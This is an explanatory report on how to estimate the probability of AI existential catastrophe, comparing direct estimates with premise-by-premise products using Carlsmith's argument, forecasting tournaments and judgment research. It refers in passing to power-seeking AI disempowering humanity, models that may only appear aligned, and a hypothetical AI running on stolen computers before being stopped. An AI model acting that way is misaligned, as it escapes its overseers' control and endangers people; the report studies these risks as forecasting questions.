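A follow-up project by the Forecasting Research Institute gave people more time. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The median concerned participant worked for 31 hours and the median sceptic for 80.

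The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final figures differ by a factor of about 170, which shows how far apart direct estimates can be even when people have thought about the same question for weeks. FRI had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so this does not measure the usual gap between experts and superforecasters.

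The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics was much smaller when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included a wider set of harms, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group then gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Someone comparing the sceptics' 0.12% with a premise-by-premise estimate that had no deadline could easily mistake this disagreement about timing for an effect of the method.

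Both groups put the probability of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, so that premise explains almost none of the gap. They disagreed more about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Good Judgment's superforecasters similarly disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about what would happen after people deployed dangerous systems.

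The project also found a reason to distrust any comparison between people who choose to work through premises and people who don't. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help with forecasting. People who already think the risk is high may therefore be more likely to work through premises. If so, their estimates could be higher than other people's even if the method itself lowered every estimate.

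A commenter on the project offered a simpler explanation for the preference. Sceptics can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who expects the future to differ from the past has to explain why, and that explanation will have steps. Another commenter noted that the concerned group's summary started from the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. On that view, the group's long argument was about survival rather than catastrophe.

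More recent direct estimates fall within the same wide range. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of the 5 percentage points. These forecasters have an incentive to give low estimates, because they would not lose points for predicting survival if everyone died.

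### Probabilities chosen to fit a total

*The Economics of p(doom)* lists four probabilities next to the published total of each of several well-known people. Growiec and Prettner, the economists who wrote it, chose these probabilities themselves to be consistent with the totals, so the paper does not supply the missing pairs of estimates. They describe the four probabilities as illustrations that should not be attributed to the people named, and say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for these probabilities.

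The close match between the products and the totals is therefore not evidence about either method. Readers also can't infer the four probabilities from a total, because many combinations give the same result. Growiec and Prettner get 19% for Bengio by setting all four probabilities at 50%. They get 20% for Amodei by setting transformative AI at 100%, takeover and misalignment at 30% each, and failure to stay correctable at 50%.

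In one illustration, Growiec and Prettner reproduce the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% by giving transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving and setting the other three probabilities at 10%. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI by 2100 a 60% chance, and the sceptics in FRI's later project gave powerful AI by then a 90% chance. These figures are higher partly because Growiec and Prettner require AI that can do every valuable job better than people can. Replacing 20% with 60% and leaving the other figures unchanged would raise the total to 1.1%. To keep the total at 0.38%, a person who accepted the 60% would have to be more confident than Growiec and Prettner assume that AI will not take over, or that it will be safe if it does.

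### An experiment that would isolate the method

Researchers could isolate the effect of method by randomly assigning people to give either direct or premise-by-premise estimates. They would recruit everyone from one pool, give them the same background reading, and ask about the same outcome by the same date. They would also have everyone answer in percentages, because the answer format made a large difference in FRI's public surveys.

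Three groups would be better than two:

- The *outcome group* reads a definition of the catastrophe and gives one probability for it.
- The *reading group* reads the same definition and all six premises, but still gives only one probability.
- The *premise group* gives a probability for each premise, and the researchers do the multiplication.

Comparing the outcome and reading groups would show how seeing the argument laid out changes people's estimates. The premises might raise estimates by reminding people of dangers they had forgotten, or lower them by making catastrophe seem to require too many things to be likely. Any difference between the reading and premise groups would show the effect of judging the parts separately. A study with only the outcome and premise groups could not separate these two effects.

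The premise group would also have to estimate the chance of the same catastrophe if at least one premise failed. Otherwise, the group's totals would be too low because they would omit those cases.

The experiment would need many people because estimates of AI risk vary widely. Among Good Judgment's superforecasters who worked alone, the totals typically differed from their geometric mean by a factor of about seven, even after excluding three forecasters who gave zero or less than one in ten million. Researchers would therefore need about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference, or more than 600 in each group if they kept the two tiny but non-zero answers. If they split the tournament's 88 superforecasters into two groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

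Researchers would need fewer people if they asked each person twice. Two equal groups would use both methods a few weeks apart, one starting with a direct estimate and the other with the premises. A third group would need to use the same method both times, because people's estimates can drift with their mood, as Carlsmith's did. The researchers could then subtract ordinary drift from the change between methods. People might remember their first answer and try to match it, as Carlsmith's reviewers may have done, so comparing only first answers would still be the cleanest test.

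A consistent gap would show that the method affects the estimate, but not which method is more accurate. To test accuracy, the same participants would also have to forecast shorter chains of events that resolve within a year or two, such as whether a company will announce a product, win approval for it and then start selling it. Researchers could score the direct and multiplied forecasts of the whole chain, and check whether the method that gave lower estimates of AI catastrophe also gave forecasts that proved too low once the outcomes were known.

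## Which method makes better use of evidence that people cannot state?

A person's direct estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe may differ from the product of the probabilities she gives the premises because she knows something that none of the premises covers. For example, an engineer who has worked at several AI companies may distrust how they handle warnings without being able to list the incidents that led her to. A good estimate should reflect her distrust if it is well founded. If it comes from a bad week or gloomy colleagues, the estimate should leave it out, or other people should at least be able to spot it.

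### The case for direct estimates

A list of premises covers only the considerations its author thought of. Someone who believes that dramatic predictions about technology usually fail has a reason to doubt Carlsmith's argument as a whole, but none of his six premises is about that. They can account for it in one step by estimating the probability directly.

People also differ in how they weigh the same considerations. After superforecasters reviewed his report, Carlsmith said that much depends on how people weigh various considerations, and less on which ones they have thought of. He added that weights are harder to argue about, but that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in choosing them. Two forecasters could write identical paragraphs about the chance that early accidents will serve as warnings, yet one could estimate the risk at 2% and the other at 20%. If one of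 them has better judgment, her estimate contains information that is missing from her written reasons.

The written reviews hardly changed Carlsmith's mind, but the superforecasters' lower estimates moved him slightly towards their view. He reasoned that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. He was treating the numbers as evidence separate from the arguments. He compares this to learning from financial markets, where prices do not seem to reflect an expectation of explosive growth from AI and come without stated reasons.

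Harms similarly says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they have spent many years looking for solutions and found none, and that Bentham's Bulldog knows almost nothing about the experiences behind their view. He thinks a non-expert who becomes as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading their book is probably making a mistake, because no single book on a controversial topic can justify that much confidence.

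Some of this evidence can be stated. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the problem of making AI safe is moderately hard or extremely hard. She also thinks that ten years of searching would have had a 70% chance of finding a solution if the problem were moderately hard, and a 5% chance if it were extremely hard. When she learns that the search failed, her probability that the problem is only moderately hard falls from 50% to 24%:

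(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 24%

She can't tell how the attempts failed just from knowing that they did. If they all failed for the same deep reason, a researcher who had worked on them might rightly give an estimate well below 24%. But the researcher's estimate might also be too low, perhaps after trying only one style of solution, or because colleagues who saw more promise in other styles had left to work elsewhere.

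### What splitting keeps and what it loses

Premise-by-premise estimates can also use most of the evidence that people cannot state. A researcher who has spent years failing to make AI safe can give a high probability to Carlsmith's premise about how difficult that is, even if she cannot explain why. Her figure is a direct estimate of the probability of a narrower claim, so it can reflect her experience and how she weighs it.

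Splitting the claim into premises also limits how far a researcher's experience counts. Soares gave far higher figures than Carlsmith both for the difficulty of making AI safe and for the chance that unsafe systems would cause a catastrophe. Years of failed work on safety could justify the higher figure for difficulty, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an unsafe system could defeat humanity. A reader who trusted Soares's total because of his experience would be trusting him on both questions.

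Splitting a claim into premises loses evidence that bears on the whole claim, such as Carlsmith's hunch that visions of the future like his are generally wrong. Adjusting every premise for the hunch does not solve this. Suppose Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate did not account for this hunch, and that he would be half as likely to have it if a catastrophe were coming as if one were not. He should then halve the odds of catastrophe, which lowers his estimate to 2.6%. If he instead halved the odds of each of his six premises, their product would fall to 0.9%, about a third of the correct figure.

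Evidence about how the premises are connected is also easy to lose. The engineer may have noticed that managers who ignore technical warnings also play down accidents afterwards. This should raise her probability that a failure will get out of hand, given that people have already deployed a dangerous system. The chain rule can account for this observation, but only if she remembers it when she estimates the later premise and adjusts far enough.

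Direct estimates have a different weakness in that nobody else can see what they rest on. Readers know that Carlsmith's overall figure moved with his mood only because he said so. One participant in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wrote that much less effort went into its estimates than readers would assume. If ten colleagues each put the risk at 30%, an outsider cannot tell whether they reached that figure independently or picked it up from one another.

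A gloomy mood can affect probability estimates for six premises as easily as a single direct estimate. But when someone gives reasons for each premise's probability, readers can compare the reasons with the numbers, as Harms did in his reply to Bentham's Bulldog.

### Formulas against expert judges

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. In a *clinical* or holistic prediction, an expert forms an overall view from all the information. In a *statistical* or mechanical prediction, a formula combines that information in the same way for every case. For example, a doctor or midwife calculates a newborn baby's Apgar score by giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and adding them up.

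These studies are relevant to tacit evidence because the experts could use anything they had noticed, including impressions they could not explain. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants, employees and students. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

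| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts had all the information that the formulas used, with one partial exception, and in many cases they had more. They were also familiar with the jobs and organisations. Even so, the formulas did better in 24 of the 25 samples. In the remaining sample, a study of 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

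Some of these results overstate the formulas' accuracy, because researchers had chosen the weights to fit the same people whose outcomes they were predicting. Under Kuncel and colleagues' strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage over the experts disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse. The formula also beat the experts in all eight samples where nobody had fitted the weights to the outcomes because every score counted equally.

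A framework called the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the reasons for an expert's success or failure:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the best formula's predictions and the outcomes.
- Rₛ is the expert's consistency, or how closely her judgments follow a formula that describes her own usual way of weighing the information.
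- G is the correlation between that formula's predictions and the best formula's.
- C shows whether she is right to depart from her usual weights. It is high if she tends to go above her formula in cases where the outcome also turns out higher than the best formula predicts.

In this research, C comes closest to measuring useful tacit evidence. If Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is zero, the expert's judgments have a correlation of 0.38 with the outcomes. A formula that always applied her usual weights would reach 0.54 because it would be perfectly consistent. With the other values unchanged, C would have to be about 0.39 for her to match the best formula's 0.6.

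According to Kuncel and colleagues, earlier research found that C is typically zero or very small, and that a formula built from an expert's past judgments usually predicts better than the expert does. A recruiter who gives one applicant's work history extra weight is therefore usually wrong to make that exception. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. On that view, people should use their tacit knowledge to judge the parts and leave the combining to arithmetic, as premise decomposition does.

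But the formulas in these studies mostly added up scores, while premise decomposition multiplies probabilities. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1979 paper by Robyn Dawes for the finding that weighted sums predict well even when the weights are rather inaccurate, as long as none has the wrong sign. If a recruiter averages five test scores and gets one of them wrong by 20 points, the average changes by only four. Products are more sensitive to such errors, so a judge who gives one of six premises 20% instead of 40% halves her answer.

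The formulas also gained from treating hundreds of applicants alike, whereas a forecast of AI catastrophe judges only one future. Consistency could still matter if the same person gives a different overall probability every week, as Carlsmith did. But nobody has measured whether people's probabilities for premises about AI are steadier than their overall probabilities.

One defence of expert judgment is that experts, unlike formulas, can adapt when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of jobs such as management have stayed much the same for decades, and that they know of no evidence for the kind of change that would make a formula fail. Their reply works well for hiring but poorly for AI, since many of the premises are about a world that would be unlike any on record.

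### Ratings of the whole and ratings of the parts

In hiring studies the expert and the formula usually start from the same test scores. Other researchers asked people to judge the parts themselves, which is closer to what someone does with a list of premises. Cornelius and Lyness (1980) asked 115 workers, such as janitors and bank tellers, to rate their own jobs on 13 scales. Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013) summarises the study, which compared three methods:

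- Workers read a list of the job's tasks and rated the whole job on each scale.
- Workers rated every task on each scale, and an algorithm calculated the ratings for the whole job.
- Workers rated every task on each scale, and then rated the whole job themselves.

The workers repeated the exercise three to eight weeks later. Alpha Architect gives the correlation with the original ratings as 0.80 for a single overall judgment, 0.82 for the algorithm, and 0.60 for workers who judged the parts and then the whole. The algorithm also produced the best agreement between workers. But single overall judgments matched the ratings of supervisors and job analysts as well as the algorithm did. Judging the parts and then the whole was the worst method on every measure.

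This is a warning for anyone who estimates the probability of each premise and then replaces the product with whatever total feels right. Carlsmith may have done something like this when he raised his overall estimate in 2022. However, Alpha Architect blames the poor result on the complexity of keeping track of ratings for every task on 13 scales, and six premises are much easier to keep track of.

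Two later studies of job ratings also compared the methods. In *Call Me Old Fashioned*, ratings built from parts agreed better with an outside analysis of the job than overall ratings did. *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity* compared overall ratings from O*NET, an American database of occupations, with ratings that researchers had calculated from many separate activities. The two sets agreed poorly, which is evidence that the choice of method matters but doesn't show which set was more accurate.

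The US National Institutes of Health had refused to have reviewers score research proposals by separate criteria, because nobody had tested the method on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports two experiments meant to fill that gap. In the first, at a scientific convention, some people gave each talk one overall rating and others rated it on five criteria. Those who used the five criteria agreed with one another better in four of six sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. The second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction that was not significant.

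The ratings by criteria also varied less in 35 of 43 sessions. Some of this may be because an average of five ratings contains less random error than a single rating. Agreement is also a limited test, because the talks had no correct score and raters who share a prejudice will agree. If overall ratings vary partly because each listener noticed something different, a method that makes listeners agree might remove useful evidence.

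The education researcher Royce Sadler defends overall judgment on roughly these grounds. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) examines the common practice of telling students in advance which criteria markers will use. In a keynote address, Sadler recommends making an overall judgment and then explaining it, because he thinks criteria fixed beforehand have weak theoretical support and often lead to unsound judgments. For example, a marker may find that an essay meets every criterion and is still dull. Sadler offers an argument rather than experimental evidence. His argument applies best when the marker can read the finished work, and someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has nothing comparable to examine.

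### Highway engineers

Most of this research compares an expert's judgment with a formula that researchers built. *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1987) instead compares experts' intuition with formulas the experts wrote themselves. An earlier technical report, *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), gives detailed results for 21 highway engineers.

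Each engineer judged how attractive and safe 40 rural roads in Colorado were, and how much traffic they could carry. He first judged the roads from film. At least a week later, he judged them from bar graphs of their features, such as lane width and curves per mile. Finally, he wrote formulas to calculate the answers from those features. The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between his answers and a standard for each question. The table shows how many engineers were more accurate with the film or the graphs than with their own formulas.

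| Question | Standard | Film or graphs beat the formula | With slips and inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | Ratings by 91 citizens | 3 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Safety | Accident rates over seven years | 11 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Capacity | A standard engineering manual | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Hammond and colleagues correctly conclude that analysis is not always superior to intuition, but the table makes intuition look stronger than it was because it compares each formula with two other methods. If all three methods were equally good, the film or the graphs would beat the formula for about two thirds of the engineers, or 14 of 21. The formulas lost slightly less often than that on safety and capacity, and far less often on attractiveness. They may also have benefited from coming last, after the engineers had judged the same roads twice.

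The result for attractiveness is the most relevant to tacit evidence, because the engineers had no theory of what makes a road attractive. One expected to have zero confidence and said that, if asked how he had made his judgments, he would have to answer "I don't know". Most of them could think of no better method than adding up the features. Yet for 18 of the 21, this crude sum matched the citizens' ratings better than their judgments by eye did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the effect of inconsistency. The engineers seem to have been adding up the same features less reliably when they judged by eye.

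The engineers' formulas still relied partly on intuition. Fourteen of the citizens had looked at the film and rated each road's features, such as its colour and vegetation, and the formulas combined the averages of those ratings arithmetically.

The formulas sometimes failed badly. One engineer wrote 0.8 where he meant 0.08, which gave the most weight to the features he thought least important. Another added a minus sign by mistake, and his answers correlated at −0.57 with the roads' capacity. Correcting that and a smaller mistake raised the correlation to 0.88 and moved him from last place to first. Such mistakes did almost no harm to the formulas for attractiveness, most of which were simple sums, but much more harm to those for capacity, most of which were not simple sums.

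A premise-by-premise estimate can be wrong if the forecaster forgets to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier premises, as one or two of Good Judgment's superforecasters may have done. A direct estimate can't go wrong this way because it doesn't use a formula.

Hammond and colleagues had expected intuition to do best on questions with many overlapping clues and no accepted method for combining them. The attractiveness of roads fitted that description, but it was the question where intuition did worst. AI catastrophe fits it too, but given the result for roads, that is not a strong reason to favour direct estimates.

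### When can people trust an intuition?

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when people should trust an expert's intuition. They had expected to disagree on many points, because Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgment and Klein had spent much of his career encouraging executives to rely on expert intuition. They concluded that the environment must be regular enough for clues to predict outcomes, and that the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities, which requires feedback. How confident the expert feels is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right.

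People may learn very little from experience without feedback. In the study by Cornelius and Lyness, people who had held their jobs longer were no better at rating them, though better-educated people were better at it. A bank teller soon finds out if her cash drawer is short, but nobody tells her whether she has rated her job correctly.

A direct estimate of AI catastrophe meets neither condition, because no such catastrophe has happened for people to learn from. Its best defence is that it may draw on intuitions people learned elsewhere. A superforecaster who has answered hundreds of questions has had plenty of feedback on how often surprising things happen, and may have a well-trained sense that dramatic predictions usually fail. But that sense comes mostly from questions about the next few months or years, and Carlsmith notes that superforecasters' record on long-term questions is less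 proven. It is also unclear whether AI catastrophe belongs with the dramatic predictions that usually fail, and practice at forecasting elections would not settle that.

Some of Carlsmith's premises come closer to meeting the conditions. People who build AI systems can guess what the next system will be able to do and find out within months whether they were right, which should improve their judgment about feasibility, at least for the near future. People who sell software learn which products customers will pay for, which is relevant to whether companies will have strong incentives to build systems that plan and act for themselves.

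The premise about difficulty is harder to classify. Researchers get constant feedback on whether their methods make present systems behave well, but they disagree about how to interpret it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the friendly behaviour of today's models is a good sign. Harms thinks these models only look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm, and says he would not believe they were aligned even if they showed no misbehaviour in tests. His reason is that human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong. But if good results could not change his mind, his years of experience have not been the kind of practice that Kahneman and Klein describe. Bentham's Bulldog faces a similar problem if good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

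In judging the damage premise, people who investigate accidents and cyberattacks can draw on the many small failures they have seen and what they have learned about how quickly organisations react. But none of them has seen AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and nobody has any feedback on whether such a failure would grow until humanity had permanently lost control. The last premise is largely an ethical question, so even seeing humanity lose control might not settle it.

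The later premises are even harder to judge because they assume the earlier ones. An investigator may know how governments respond to accidents today, but she may not be able to tell how much of that experience would apply in a world where the earlier premises are true.

Splitting the argument into premises lets people use trained intuition where they have it, but they have it mainly for the premises that matter least to the disagreement. If Carlsmith were certain of the feasibility premise, his product would rise only to 7.9%. If he instead adopted the superforecasters' median of 5% for disempowerment, it would fall to 0.6%. Neither he nor the superforecasters have had any practice at judging the probability of disempowerment.

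## How can the two estimates be used together?

Someone who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe both directly and premise by premise can use any gap between the two figures to look for mistakes. For example, they might accept all of Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities, which multiply to about 5%, but answer 15% when asked directly about the same kind of catastrophe by 2070.

Both figures could be right if AI causes a catastrophe by some other route in about 10% of the futures in which at least one premise fails. If she can name routes that justify that probability, she can keep all her numbers. Otherwise, she needs to change at least one of the numbers.

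Soares looked for explanations of this kind in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought his 77% estimate was a bit too low, probably because of the multiple-stage fallacy and because some catastrophes would not fit all three premises. If he had underestimated the premises, he should raise their probabilities, but if the gap comes from catastrophes that don't fit the premises, he should leave those probabilities unchanged and add the probability of the other catastrophes separately.

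### Probabilities as imperfect measurements

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that probability theory helps people find inconsistencies in their opinions but gives them no way to decide which opinion to give up. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, proposed a way to choose. They compare the problem to surveying. A surveyor's measurements of distances and angles never quite fit the laws of geometry, so the surveyor looks for the positions that best fit the measurements. Similarly, Lindley and colleagues assume that a person has coherent underlying probabilities and that the numbers she states are imperfect measurements of them.

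In its simplest form, their method finds the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from the stated ones. In one of their examples, a man gives himself a 40% chance of getting cancer at some point and a 70% chance of dying from it if he does. Together, these two premises imply a 28% chance of dying from cancer, but his direct estimate is 35%.

Suppose his three answers have independent errors of the same typical size, and call the square of that size 1. The direct estimate then has a variance of 1, and the product has a variance of about 0.4² + 0.7², or 0.65. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives:

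(28% / 0.65 + 35% / 1) / (1 / 0.65 + 1) = 31%

The result is about two and a half times as precise as his direct answer, where precision is the inverse of the variance, so his typical error would fall by a little over a third.

That gain depends on the errors being independent, but Lindley and colleagues point out that people often consider the same things when they judge an event directly and conditionally. In another of their examples, someone puts the chance of an energy crisis at 70%. She also puts it at 50% if a new solar technology arrives and 80% if it does not, and she gives the technology an even chance of arriving. Reconciling these judgments gives 67%. If the errors are independent and the even chance is exactly right, this figure is three times as precise as the direct answer. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is still 67% but only one and a half times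 as precise.

The formula would give the same threefold gain if she split the question by the result of a coin toss unrelated to energy. But she would then be answering the same question three times, so she should expect little real gain.

Lindley and colleagues suggest asking the person for a range around each answer and giving more weight to answers with narrower ranges. They admit that asking how the errors are correlated may be too demanding.

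### Closing a gap between 5% and 15%

For small probabilities, Lindley and colleagues prefer to work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An error of five percentage points matters little at 50% and a great deal at 5%, and log-odds reflect this. To average two probabilities in log-odds, take the geometric mean of their odds. A probability of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, and 15% has odds of 3 to 17:

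√(1/19 × 3/17) = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of about 9%.

Equal weights are roughly right here if all seven of the woman's judgments have independent errors of the same typical size, s, in log-odds. The product, P, then has a typical error of about:

s√((1 − p₁)² + … + (1 − p₆)²) / (1 − P)

With Carlsmith's figures, the error in the premise-by-premise estimate comes to 1.06s, barely more than the error in the direct estimate. Premises that are already likely add very little to this error. Other assumptions about the errors lead to different answers.

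| Assumption about the errors | Reconciled estimate |
|---|---|
| All seven have the same typical size and are independent | 9% |
| The same, but the direct estimate's error is twice as large | 7% |
| Same size, with a correlation of 0.5 among the premises only | 12% |
| Same size, with a correlation of 0.5 among all seven | 16% |

The last figure is higher than both of the original estimates. If her general outlook influences all seven answers, it changes the product more than the direct estimate, because the product includes the same error six times. A product below the direct estimate is then a sign that her outlook was too optimistic, and correcting for this raises the combined estimate to slightly above 15%. Reconciling the two estimates therefore doesn't always mean choosing a number between them. A judge who doesn't know how her errors are related has little reason to be confident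 in the 9%.

She also has to decide what to do with the premises. The table shows three sets of changes, and its first column gives Carlsmith's figures.

| Premise | 2021 figure | All odds × 1.8 | Last five odds × 2.1 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 77% | 65% | 70% |
| Incentives | 80% | 88% | 89% | 82% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 55% | 58% | 49% |
| Damage | 65% | 77% | 79% | 70% |
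| Disempowerment | 40% | 55% | 58% | 49% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **15%** | **15%** | **9%** |

If she trusts her 15% and thinks the same caution affected all six answers, it makes sense to multiply the odds of every premise by 1.8. This changes each premise by at most 15 percentage points but triples their product. If she thinks she failed to update on the earlier premises, she should leave feasibility unchanged, since it comes first, and multiply the odds of the other five by about 2.1.

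The least-squares column shows the compromise if the errors are independent and equal in size. This compromise changes the 40% premises most and the 95% premise very little, because the same change in log-odds affects the product more when a premise is less likely. It also lowers her direct estimate to 9%.

She may instead have good reason to keep the 5% and give up the 15%. For example, she may have given the 15% just after reading a vivid story about an AI takeover, while her reasons for each premise still convince her on review. Or she may find one specific mistake. A mistake in the difficulty premise alone can't explain the whole gap, because raising that premise even to 100% would bring the product only to 12.8%. Raising difficulty and disempowerment to about 68% each would close the gap.

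Whichever repair she chooses, she gets at best a better measurement of her own opinion. Lindley and colleagues separately consider what someone else should believe after hearing it. They imagine a meteorologist who gives a 60% chance of rain before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. These forecasts are consistent with each other, yet anyone who knew the meteorologist's record could be certain of rain on hearing "60%". Listeners need such a record to correct a forecaster in this way, and nobody has one for AI catastrophe.

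The method also assumes that there is an underlying opinion to measure. Someone who has never thought about whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment may make up a number when asked. Lindley and colleagues call their model an idealisation and accept that people could often resolve their inconsistencies in whatever way seems best to them. The model adds the requirement that a person state how far she trusts each of her answers before she combines them.

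### Averaging one person's estimates

There is some experimental evidence that people can improve an estimate by averaging it with another of their own. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. The students then dated the events again, but half of them first had to assume that their original answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and decide whether it was too early or too late.

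| What the first estimate was averaged with | Reduction in error | How often the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary second estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| A second estimate after arguing against the first | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's first estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The last column shows why averaging helps. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, their errors partly cancel, and the average is closer to the truth than the first estimate as long as the second estimate's error is less than three times as large as the first's. If both estimates err in the same direction, the average improves on the first only when the second is more accurate.

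Working through premises may make a judge consider things she ignored in her direct estimate, much as arguing against their first answers did for the students. But averaging 5% with 15% improves on both estimates only if the right figure is near 10%. If her evidence supports 3%, both estimates are too high, and the average is worse than the 5% she got by multiplying the probabilities of the premises.

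The size of the benefit is also disputed. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* re-examined the data and argued that the advantage of the special instructions disappears under accuracy measures that don't depend on how often people repeat their first answer exactly. On this account, people may sense when they can't improve an answer, and making them change it anyway doesn't help. The criticism concerns the instructions more than the averaging. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight studies, including their own, as evidence that averaging several estimates by the same person increases accuracy. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) say that waiting also helps, citing an experiment in which a delay made the errors in people's two answers more independent, presumably because they had partly forgotten the first.

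The students were dating past events, which is very different from judging the probability of a future one. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) write in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* that the average of several judges' probability estimates is generally better than the individual estimates. In the Basel experiment, asking a second person reduced error nearly twice as much as arguing with oneself. A judge with time for only one more estimate of AI risk might therefore do better to ask a well-informed colleague than to work through the premises alone, though she won't learn from the colleague's estimate where her own reasoning went wrong.

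### Splitting the question in more than one way

A judge can also compare one product with another, for example by splitting survival into premises as well as catastrophe, as Soares demands. Suppose her chain for catastrophe gives 5% and a separate calculation for survival gives 80%, with each including other routes to its outcome. The second figure implies a 20% chance of catastrophe. Lindley and colleagues treat such a pair as two readings of one probability. If she trusts both equally, she can average 5% and 20% in log-odds, which gives about 10%.

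She could also take the premises in another order or choose different ones. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, a political observer gives a 10% chance that Democrats will win both a Senate seat and a House seat. The observer then estimates the same chance twice more, once starting from the Senate race and once from the House race. Combining the three estimates gives 12.9%, with almost eight times the precision of the original answer if the errors are independent.

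Different ways of splitting the AI question into premises won't give independent estimates, but they can still expose different mistakes. For example, a chain that starts with whether AI progress is slow or rapid might reveal a belief about warning signs that, with Carlsmith's premises, is hidden in the estimate for damage. MacGregor recommended using multiple splits to estimate quantities, but nobody seems to have tested this advice experimentally on anything like AI catastrophe.

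### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has developed *conditional trees*, which connect a distant outcome to events that people can check much sooner. Forecasters look for an event that would greatly change their estimate of the outcome, then say how probable the event is and how probable the outcome would be if the event did or did not happen.

For example, suppose the woman has settled on a 9% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will spend a month running on stolen computers before anyone can stop it. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 25%, and if it does not, she would lower it to 5%:

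0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%

The question is useful because either answer would change her mind. She would learn little from a question whose answers would move her estimate only to 10% or 8.75%, even if it were popular with forecasters.

For a 2024 report, FRI interviewed AI experts and superforecasters to find such questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the new questions that would resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. This result measures how much the superforecasters expected to change their minds. It doesn't show that they would change them by the right amount, and there were only eight of them.

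Conditional trees can help a forecaster investigate a gap between her direct estimate and the product of her premise probabilities. If the stolen-computers event would raise her direct estimate to 25%, she can ask which of Carlsmith's premises it would make more likely, and by how much. If she finds that it would change none of their probabilities, either the event is evidence for a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or it frightens her more than it should. In 2030, she can also check whether she changes her estimate as she said she would.

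### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of rare accidents in nuclear power plants and spacecraft. They map the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and combine the probabilities of the steps, often using data on how frequently components fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to general-purpose AI systems, which have no comparable failure data and can't easily be broken down into components.

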